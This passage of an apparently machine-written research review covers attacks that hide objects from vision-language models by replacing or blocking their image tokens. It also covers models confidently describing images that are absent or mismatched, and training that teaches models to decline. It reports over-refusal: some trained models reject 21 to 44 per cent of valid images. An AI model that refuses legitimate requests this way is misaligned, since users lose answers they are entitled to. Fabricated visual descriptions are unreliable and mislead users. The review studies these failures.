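| Object without its outer ring | 55.3 / 31.7 | 65.5 / 43.7 | 81.9 / 72.4 |
| Object | 19.4 / 5.9 | 31.4 / 7.4 | 33.2 / 11.3 |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 11.3 / 0.7 | 15.1 / 0.6 | 23.7 / 3.8 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 10.6 / 0.3 | 12.5 / 0.3 | 20.7 / 2.0 |
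| Random tokens, at least as many as the object's | 56.6 / 35.1 | 63.9 / 45.3 | 83.0 / 70.5 |
| Random tokens, 48% of the image | 54.8 / 25.7 | 61.3 / 34.4 | 81.7 / 59.0 |

The second row matters most for anyone trying to hide an object. When the researchers replaced only the interior tokens and left those along the edge, the models listed the object almost as often as before. An attack that misses the edges may therefore do very little to hide the object. But the average probably exaggerates this for large objects, because it includes small objects, which have hardly any interior to replace.

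The surviving tokens don't have to be in the right order. Shuffling the tokens within the object left LLaVA 7B's listing accuracy unchanged at about 58 per cent, and shuffling all the tokens in the image raised it to 62 per cent. The model seems to recognise objects from an unordered collection of evidence, so a few leftover tokens can be enough wherever they are.

It is harder to hide an object from InternVL3.5 because the model receives the photograph twice, once as a small overview and once as detailed tiles, and either copy is nearly sufficient by itself. Replacing the object's tokens lowered listing accuracy by 9.5 points when done only in the overview, 6.6 points when done only in the tiles, and 50.1 points when done in both.

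The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict a token's position in the grid from its vector. The classifiers worked in the early layers of the encoder but largely failed in the last ones. At least in these encoders, a late-layer token can evidently stop encoding its position and still represent what is there. This is evidence against the simple explanation that VIP fails in the deepest layers because tokens no longer correspond to patches.

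### Answering questions about an object the model can't locate

A model may fail to locate an object but still answer questions about it correctly. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 614 photographs of two objects each, such as household items placed side by side. They replaced one object's tokens, then asked the model for a box around each object and gave it a four-option multiple-choice question about how one stood in relation to the other.

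Replacing the target object's tokens lowered Qwen2.5-VL's localisation score for the object from 84.5 to 19.6, but lowered its accuracy on the spatial question only from 96.1 to 94.8 per cent. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered accuracy to 95.4 per cent, and replacing the object's tokens along with a ring of neighbouring ones lowered it to 89.7 per cent. The results for LLaVA-1.5 are less useful because the 7B model's accuracy on intact images, 24.8 per cent, was already no better than guessing.

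Liu and colleagues conclude that spatial reasoning needs only a rough layout, not exact object boundaries. But in their photographs, a model could infer the removed object's position from the object that remains. If a picture contains a cup and a candle, and the candle is on the right, the cup is probably on the left. The block of identical average tokens could also mark where the cup used to be. Replacing both objects at once would remove the first clue, and filling the gap with tokens from elsewhere on the table would weaken the second.

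Blocking all later tokens from attending to the objects' tokens in every layer did more damage. It lowered LLaVA 13B's spatial accuracy towards chance and harmed Qwen2.5-VL more than blocking random tokens did. If the block covered both objects, the result fits the simpler explanation, because the model could no longer infer one object's position from the other's. The replacement result matters for privacy because a question that presupposes an object can still get a correct answer after the object seems to be hidden.

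### Why these studies can't give a hallucination rate

All three replacement studies excluded photographs in which the model could name the object from context alone, such as a kitchen where it still reported an oven that had been painted out. To identify these photographs, Neo and colleagues covered the object with noise, and the other two studies removed it with LaMa. Excluding them makes sense for tracing visual evidence, but it discards the cases that matter most for explaining why models report objects that aren't there. In the removal experiments in the previous section, LLaVA-1.5 still reported about 61 per cent of the removed objects.

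We also can't treat the objects still named after replacement as hallucinations. InternVL3.5 listed 20.7 per cent of objects even when two rings of neighbouring tokens were replaced as well, but traces of those objects may have remained in tokens further away. The models may have guessed some of the rest from context, since the screening wasn't perfect for this task. They listed only 58 to 83 per cent of the objects in the intact images, although the researchers had kept only objects that the models could identify, so the screening must have used a different question.

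None of the three studies counts new objects, such as a cat reported in place of the dog, or compares replacing tokens with an average to zeroing or deleting them. They therefore don't test whether an abnormal vector makes a model report objects that aren't there. Most of the photographs and code for such a test already exist. The test would apply each of the three changes to the same tokens and compare the new objects in the captions.

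### Other routes to the answer

Neo and colleagues also tried attention knockout on their open questions. They blocked the final token, which produces the first word of the answer, from attending to the object's tokens in every layer. The table shows the share of answers that became wrong, alongside the results of replacing the same tokens.

| Tokens affected | Replaced with an average | Hidden from the final token |
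|---|---|---|
| Object | 33% | 18% |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 87% | 33% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 92% | 32% |

After the knockout, two thirds of the answers were still right, so the information must have reached the final token by another route, most likely through the question tokens.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, tested how much information these tokens carry by asking InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, to describe 80 COCO photographs. Another language model compared the objects in each description with those in the original and calculated an F1 score. Scores reached only about 0.8 even when the knockout had little effect, because the comparison was noisy.

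When the generated tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, the model had only the information already stored in the tokens of the prompt "describe the image". The average F1 was still 0.4, about half of that practical maximum. When the researchers instead blocked the prompt tokens from attending to the image but let the generated tokens attend to it, the score fell to zero. In the published examples, the output was an apology or a statement that no image was available.

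The descriptions written without direct access to the image left out details and got others wrong. For a photograph of pigeons, one of them standing on a bagel, the description mentions a pigeon on a ledge with its droppings caught in mid-air, but no bagel. Another description calls a marine's white cap black. The model invented details even though no region was missing from these images and every visual token was intact. It seems to have filled in details around a rough summary of the scene, although blocking the whole image in every layer is far from normal operation. The F1 score doesn't fully capture these errors, because the judge counted no invented objects in the pigeon description and the average combines invented objects with missed ones.

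That rough summary is a poor guide to whether a particular object is present. Kaduri and colleagues kept the tokens of the prompt "describe the image" and used them to answer new yes/no questions from the MME benchmark. With these tokens alone, accuracy on object existence was 56.7 per cent, barely above chance. Adding the 5 per cent of image tokens that had received the most attention raised it to 91.7 per cent, compared with 98.3 per cent for the full model. Most of the evidence about individual objects was therefore still in the image tokens.

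### Routes a model uses and routes it could use

A model's answer may stay the same after a knockout because the model never used the blocked route, or because it switched to another one. Salazar and colleagues used causal patching to distinguish these possibilities. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two photographs with the same question, such as "What is the person holding?", but different correct answers. They then copied the question tokens' vectors from the second run into the first, in every layer, so that the question tokens and the image tokens supported different answers.

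The second column of the table shows how often the answer followed the question tokens. The next two show how accuracy changed, in percentage points, after a knockout in every layer. For the last column, the researchers gave the model a picture of random noise and inserted the question tokens from a run with the real photograph.

| Task on natural images | Answers that followed the question tokens | Final token blocked from image | Question tokens blocked from image | Accuracy with a noise image |
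|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9% |
| Spatial relation between objects | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9% |
| Object's position in the image | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8% |

The model normally uses the image tokens directly to name an object. Blocking that route did not hurt its performance, because the question tokens held enough information to serve as what the researchers call a fallback. Even without blocking, the model relied much more on the question tokens when the question listed the possible answers.

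This helps to explain why Kaduri and colleagues found so little about individual objects in their question tokens. "Describe the image" doesn't single out any object, whereas "What is the person holding?" does, so its tokens are more likely to store the object's identity. This explanation is tentative because the tests also differ in model and scoring.

How long a model needs access to the image depends on whether it answers directly or reasons step by step. Osaka and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects. When it gave the number immediately, blocking attention from the answer tokens to the image caused no measurable loss of accuracy, as long as the question tokens could attend to the image. The same block lowered accuracy when the model reasoned step by step. On synthetic scenes, starting the block after 32 generated tokens still caused about two thirds of the loss caused by blocking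 from the start, but starting it after 64 tokens had little effect.

The text the model has already written explains much of this. The loss disappeared when the prompt included a text description with the colours needed for the count, but not when an otherwise similar description omitted them. In another test, the researchers replaced the stored image information with that of a different scene. The model's answers shifted towards the new scene's count, but the shift was smaller if the model had already written down the relevant colours. Once a model has written "a brown dog on the rug", hiding the dog's image tokens can't remove those words from the text it reads next.

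### Models that pass the image through one token

Some models gather much of the information about an image in a single token. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied Chameleon and Emu3, two models trained from scratch to produce both text and images. Both mark the end of an image with a special token. The study compared blocking the text tokens from attending to this end marker with blocking them from attending to the image tokens. The table gives the CIDEr scores for captions on COCO.

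| Model | No block | End marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, the marker matters more than all the image tokens together. Serra and colleagues also replaced only the marker's vector with one from a photograph of another animal. Chameleon then favoured the new animal in about 90 per cent of cases, and Emu3 did so in about 75 per cent. The same change had no effect on LLaVA-OneVision, which draws on many image tokens.

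Serra and colleagues did not block individual objects, but their results imply that stopping Chameleon's text tokens from attending to a dog's patches would probably not hide the dog if the marker had already attended to them. The block would also have to stop the marker from attending to those patches.

### A few heads carry most of the information

Attention heads are another possible target. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* describes an experiment with 50 photographs and a copy of each from which software had removed the object. The researchers ran the model on the edited copy but inserted the output of one attention head from the run on the original. They measured how much of the difference this restored:

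$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $P$ is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. If $P$ is 5 for the edited image, 2 for the original and 3 after the insertion, the head has restored two thirds of the difference. Most heads scored close to zero. Those that mattered were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5.

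Blocking attention to the object in groups of four layers gave similar results. It did the most damage in the early and middle layers of LLaVA and in the middle and later layers of InternVL3.5, so a block designed for one model may miss the important layers of another. Switching off the important heads would be a crude way to hide one object, because the model presumably uses many of the same heads to recognise others.

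### Why random dropping does so little

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and colleagues dropped 75 per cent of the image tokens at random, and POPE scores fell by only about 3 per cent. This appears to conflict with the replacement studies, where replacing the 8 per cent of tokens that covered an object stopped LLaVA from listing it in most cases.

The difference is mostly a matter of which tokens survive. If each token has a 75 per cent chance of being lost, the chance that an object with $n$ tokens loses all of them is roughly

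$$0.75^n$$

The chance that random dropping removes all 80 tokens of the dog in the example photograph is about one in ten billion. On average, 20 of them remain. An object with 13 tokens, the average in Neo and colleagues' photographs, has about a 2 per cent chance of disappearing completely, and one with four tokens has a 32 per cent chance. Since the model can often recognise an object from only some of its tokens, random dropping leaves most objects visible to it.

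POPE also makes the loss look smaller than it is, because a model that has lost evidence can still correctly answer "no" to the half of the questions about absent objects. If dropping tokens made a model miss another 6 per cent of the objects that are present and changed nothing else, its overall accuracy would fall by only 3 points. The model may also correctly answer "yes" about some objects it can no longer detect, because they suit the scene.

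In Neo and colleagues' experiments, the effect of removing tokens depended heavily on the type of question. Replacing 250 random tokens made LLaVA-1.5 leave the object out of 24 per cent of its descriptions but changed none of its yes/no answers. The sample was small, but LLaVA-Phi behaved similarly, with 21 per cent of descriptions and 2 per cent of yes/no answers affected. A good POPE score after many tokens are dropped is therefore weak evidence that the model still has detailed information about the image.

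### When blocking a region hides an object

Someone who wants to hide the dog by replacing its tokens should also replace a margin around it. For the dog's 8-by-10 box, one ring of neighbours increases the area from 80 to 120 tokens, and two rings increase it to 168, or 29 per cent of the image. For the small objects that Neo and colleagues studied, a single ring more than doubled the number of tokens. A lamp beside the dog could easily fall within that margin, so hiding the dog more thoroughly may also remove parts of the scene that the caption should preserve. None of the replacement studies measured this loss.

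BCR has the same conflict, because the neighbouring tokens that its preservation loss protects may already hold information about the object. The box usually leaves some margin around the object's outline, but an object that fills its box has little margin at the edges.

Attention to the region has to be blocked before the question tokens are processed. Osaka and colleagues found that blocking only the answer tokens is too late for a short answer. In a conversation, tokens from earlier questions and answers may also hold information about the object. It is safest to remove the object before the encoder runs.

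Even then, the model may report the object because it is common in that kind of scene. Asking the same question about a copy of the photograph with the object inpainted out would help distinguish such guesses from cases where information about the object gets past the attention block.

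## What models say when the whole image is missing, and whether they can learn to decline

The most extreme form of suppression is to withhold the whole image. No visual tokens then reach the language model, so it receives no abnormal vectors or damaged background. Anything it reports about the image must come from the question and its training.

Models often answer questions about an image that nobody supplied. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) give that name to confident descriptions of missing images. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them as text alone through the companies' APIs. The models included several versions of GPT-5 and Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, many of which have since been replaced by newer models. On average, they confidently described visual details more than 60 per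 cent of the time. GPT-5 judged the answers and counted every one that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty, so the rate may include some vague answers that described nothing.

With no image, the models invented answers that fit the questions but disagreed with one another. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate as BYR 3342 and the size of a crowd as exactly 98 people. Asked about an object in the sky, it described Mars, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon and GPT-4.1 described Saturn.

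Prompt wording had a large effect. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Models pointed out the missing image more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question largely removed that difference. Models can evidently invent visual content without abnormal visual tokens. However, nearly all of these prompts presuppose an image, which also misleads the model.

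### Benchmark answers without the image

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy on average, partly by luck. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (48 per cent) correctly without images, compared with 76 per cent with images. Random guessing among four options would give 25 per cent.

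In a follow-up test, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, then tested the same models on the rest with images. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with up to five options per question, accuracy fell from 61–69 per cent to 15–23 per cent, about what random guessing would give. The remaining questions may be harder. The text had also suggested wrong answers to them, and the models may have kept to those answers even when they had the image.

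GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model works differently when it treats an image as present, but they acknowledge that they haven't identified the internal mechanism. The instruction could also have made GPT-5.1 less likely to choose an option.

### Looking for mirages when the image is present

A model that can answer without an image may also ignore an image it is given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the hidden states of two open VLMs, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and as grounded if the model objected to the missing image. These labels are rough, since a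 model could read the image properly and still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

To keep the wording of the questions from giving the label away, the researchers paraphrased each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image but different labels. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a vector $h$ from inside the model:

$$p(\text{mirage} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

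The probe learns the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of a classifier that uses only the words of the answer. The last column shows the accuracy of a probe that uses the difference between the hidden states with and without the image.

| Model | Benchmark | Linear probe | Words only | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
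| Ovis2.5 | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5 | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5 | MedXpertQA (medicine) | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | MedXpertQA (medicine) | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

The hidden states seem to contain some information about whether an answer is mirage-like, but in two rows the linear probe beats the word classifier by only one to three points. The difference probe's high scores are less informative than they seem, because the probe partly repeats the comparison that defined the labels. The labels come from comparing the answers with and without the image, and the hidden states include those of the answer's words.

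Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two mechanisms. With a textual bias, the model answers from the question alone. With a spurious image, it builds a false visual representation and answers from that. They measure how much the question's text helps a model towards the correct answer $a^*$:

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing)$$

Here $Q$ is the real question and $Q_\varnothing$ is an empty one, "What is the answer?". If the real question raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the index is 1.1. For Ovis2.5, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the text made the right answer less likely. Mirages were still common on VQA-RAD, and the probes separated them best there. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore suggest that most VQA-RAD mirages involve spurious images, while those on the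 other benchmarks involve a mix of the two mechanisms.

One of the tests by Ben-Levi and colleagues doesn't support this. If mixing the mechanisms made the other benchmarks harder to separate, probes trained only on questions that seem to need the image should have done better, but they didn't. The researchers respond that a model may need the image for different questions than a person does, and they call the division a hypothesis. Nobody has yet changed the supposed spurious image inside a model to see whether the answer changes too.

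### Checking the image before releasing an answer

A separate program could check whether an image fits the question before anyone sees the model's answer. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested this on 19,004 samples from ten benchmarks. Each question came with its own image, another image from the same benchmark, an image from a different benchmark or a black image.

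Without the check, 14 VLMs had mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0 per cent of all samples. The highest possible rate was 75 per cent, because a quarter of the samples had the right image. On the wrong and black images alone, the models answered between 76 and 100 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate.

The detector, called TC-LIA, uses a separate CLIP model. At each layer, it measures how similar every patch is to the question and averages the ten best matches. Miah and colleagues expect a relevant image to match the question better in the later layers, so they combine four measurements:

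$$\text{score} = 0.5\,s_{\text{final}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{late}} + 0.15\,(s_{\text{late}} - s_{\text{early}}) + 0.1\,\text{slope}$$

The final similarity $s_{\text{final}}$ compares the whole image with the question. The terms $s_{\text{early}}$ and $s_{\text{late}}$ are the average similarities over the first and second halves of the layers, and the slope is the trend in similarity across the layers. Together with a simple test for blank images, the score cut the mirage rate to 7.5 per cent, or 10 per cent of the wrong and black images. A classifier using only the final similarity reached 7.7 per cent, so following the similarity through the layers adds little.

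The detector also rejects many good images. It sorted 83.5 per cent of the samples correctly into matching, unrelated and blank. Bad images that it accepted made up 7.5 per cent of the samples, which leaves 9 per cent for other errors. Blank images caused almost no errors, so most of these must be matching images that it rejected. Only a quarter of the samples were matching images, so the detector rejected up to 36 per cent of them. A larger system that also asks the VLM to classify the image had, at its best, a mirage rate of 6.4 per cent and an accuracy of 88.4 per cent. By the same calculation, it rejected up to 21 per cent of matching images.

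Wrong images are hardest to detect when they are the same kind of image as the right one. The detector scored the matching image above a wrong one about 90 per cent of the time when the wrong image came from another benchmark, but 74 per cent of the time when it came from the same benchmark. For one set of chest X-rays, it did no better than chance.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training loss, which rewards a model for giving the recorded answer $A$ to a question $Q$ about an image $V$. They compare the best model that ignores images with the best model that uses them:

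$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores image}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{uses image}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to "What colour is the banana?" is "yellow" in 19 of 20 training photographs and "green" in the other. A model can get its average loss down to 0.20 without using the photographs, so using them can lower the loss by at most another 0.20. For a yes/no question with evenly split answers, using the image can lower the loss by up to 0.69. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image when the answer is predictable from the question.

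The second part of the argument is that ordinary training data pair every question with a suitable image. The loss never covers an absent or mismatched image, so nothing in training determines what the model does with one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then averages over the images $v$ that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)\,dv$$

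The model behaves as if it had inferred an image and answered from it. The averaging is an assumption, but it fits one of Asadi and colleagues' results. When Gemini 3 Pro gave diagnoses for medical images that didn't exist, it reported diseases more often than normal findings, which we would expect if medical images in training data tend to show something noteworthy.

The remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the connector to match each question with its own image rather than other images. The second trains small add-on matrices in the language model. It shows the model each question four times, with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. For the last three, the correct response is to decline. Neither stage changes the vision encoder.

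Across ten models and 15 training runs, the mirage rate on black and wrong images fell from 45–88 per cent before training to 3–18 per cent after. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL 7B before training and after four runs that differed only in their random seed.

| Version | Mirages, black image | Mirages, wrong image, same field | Mirages, wrong image, other field | Valid images refused | Accuracy, valid images |
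|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 37.5% | 23.7% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
| Run 1 | 1.1% | 35.4% | 6.7% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| Run 2 | 0.0% | 15.5% | 0.9% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| Run 3 | 0.0% | 15.8% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Run 4 | 0.3% | 30.9% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

The model easily learns to decline black images, because it can recognise one without considering the question. The runs that best handled wrong images from the same field also refused about a quarter of the valid ones. One run on another model, InternVL3, refused 44 per cent of valid images. Ahmed and colleagues can shift this balance after training by making refusal more or less likely, so a large part of the difference between runs is how readily the model declines. The mirage rates are probably too high, because the automated judge flagged more answers as mirages than human reviewers did.

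Most of the benefit comes from the second stage. On Qwen2.5-VL, that stage alone did about as well as the full method, while the first stage alone raised the mirage rate from 45 to 73 per cent. A model seems to learn to decline the kinds of bad input it was trained on, with limited transfer to others. A model trained on valid and black images stopped producing mirages for black images but still produced them for 92 per cent of wrong images. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall mirage rate at 77 per cent.

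### Natural gaps in video

Real recordings often don't contain the answer to a question about the scene. The object may be out of frame or too blurred to read, or the event may happen after the clip ends. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,721 questions about 598 ordinary videos and sorted them by whether the video contains the answer, only clues to it, or nothing relevant. When there are only clues, the best response is to guess and say that the guess is uncertain.

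The ten models tested almost never guessed in this way. When asked simply for a short answer, they gave a definite answer to at least 93 per cent of the questions with clues and a suitable guess to at most 3.3 per cent. Their answers did use the clues, agreeing with them on average for 77 per cent of these questions with the video and 48 per cent without it.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced some clips with blank ones or with clips from another collection. The table shows how often five models declined to answer when given the plain prompt.

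| Model | Blank clip | Unrelated clip | Natural gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 73.0% | 58.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.0% | 66.8% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.5% | 20.3% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The two commercial models detected artificial gaps more often than natural ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the original clip contained the answers to the questions in the first two columns but not to those in the last. Still, tests with blank images probably overestimate how well such models detect that part of the evidence is missing.

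Removing the video had a different effect from blanking it. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 48 per cent of the unanswerable questions in the full set when it had the video, but only 5 per cent without it. An obviously abnormal input seems to make this model more cautious, whereas we would expect the opposite if abnormality itself made it invent answers. The smaller open models answered almost regardless of the input.

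Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse whenever the video didn't show the answer made it refuse too often. With a prompt that allowed answers, guesses and refusals, it refused 92 per cent of the questions where the video gave only clues to the answer, and its refusals of answerable questions rose from 2.7 to 15.7 per cent. In a second version, the researchers changed only the 147 training examples with clues, so that the target response was a guess with a reason. Suitable guesses rose from 1.6 to 40.4 per cent, and refusals of answerable questions stayed at about 2 per cent.

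### From a missing image to a missing region

When an attack suppresses only the dog, the rug and the sofa still limit what could plausibly be there. Ahmed and colleagues' equation covers absent images, but we can extend it to a missing region $r$ with the rest of the image $b$ intact:

$$p(a \mid q, b) = \int p(a \mid q, b, r)\,\hat{p}(r \mid b, q)\,dr$$

If the model fills in the region this way, the objects it invents should fit the scene, and it should invent fewer where the region most likely contains more background. A bare patch of rug is common, so the model may report nothing there, whereas a gap between kitchen cupboards suggests an oven. The video results are consistent with this, since the models guessed much more accurately when they could see the surrounding scene. But the equation can't explain why a model reported fireworks in an underwater photograph after VIP.

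The question itself may also name the object. "What breed is the dog?" presupposes a dog, just as a question about a number plate presupposes a photograph. Zhang and colleagues found that five models accepted a false premise in 19 to 47 per cent of cases under the plain prompt. When an unanswerable question suggested a wrong answer, such as "Is it an accordion?", the three open models adopted it 19 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 6 and 11 per cent for the two commercial ones. An attacked model might therefore describe a dog it can't detect, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the attack had failed to hide the dog.

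A detector of blank or unrelated images would probably pass a photograph in which only one region, such as a dog, has been suppressed. That is correct if the question is about the sofa, which is still visible. If the question is about the dog, the outcome depends on whether the perturbation also affects the detector's own CLIP encoder. If it doesn't, the detector finds a good match for "dog" and lets the VLM's wrong answer through. A large disagreement between the detector and the VLM could be a useful warning of an attack, but TC-LIA doesn't check for one.

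Declining is sometimes the wrong response. If someone asks for a caption, the model should describe the room and perhaps add that one area is unclear, but TIDE teaches it to reject the whole question. After a successful re-encoding attack such as BCR, the model has no sign that anything is missing, so "no" is a reasonable answer to "Is there a dog?". Training a model to decline can't recover the hidden object. At best, it could stop the model from naming a cat in place of the dog, which would help someone who hides an object for privacy.

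None of these remedies seems to have been tried against a suppression attack. In the nearest test, Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images or covered their centres. The refusal rate of a Qwen2.5-VL model trained with the second stage alone rose from 22 to 75 per cent as the blur increased, and it also rose as the covering became more severe. The model evidently responds to partial damage it can detect. But the researchers didn't check whether the damage had removed what the question asked about, and an optimised perturbation may not affect the encoder in the same way as blur or a black square.

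A direct test would be fairly simple because TIDE leaves the vision encoder unchanged. A photograph altered by VIP would produce the same encoder features in the original model and the trained one. Researchers could caption the attacked photographs with both models and count the invented objects, then repeat the test with a model trained to make cautious guesses.
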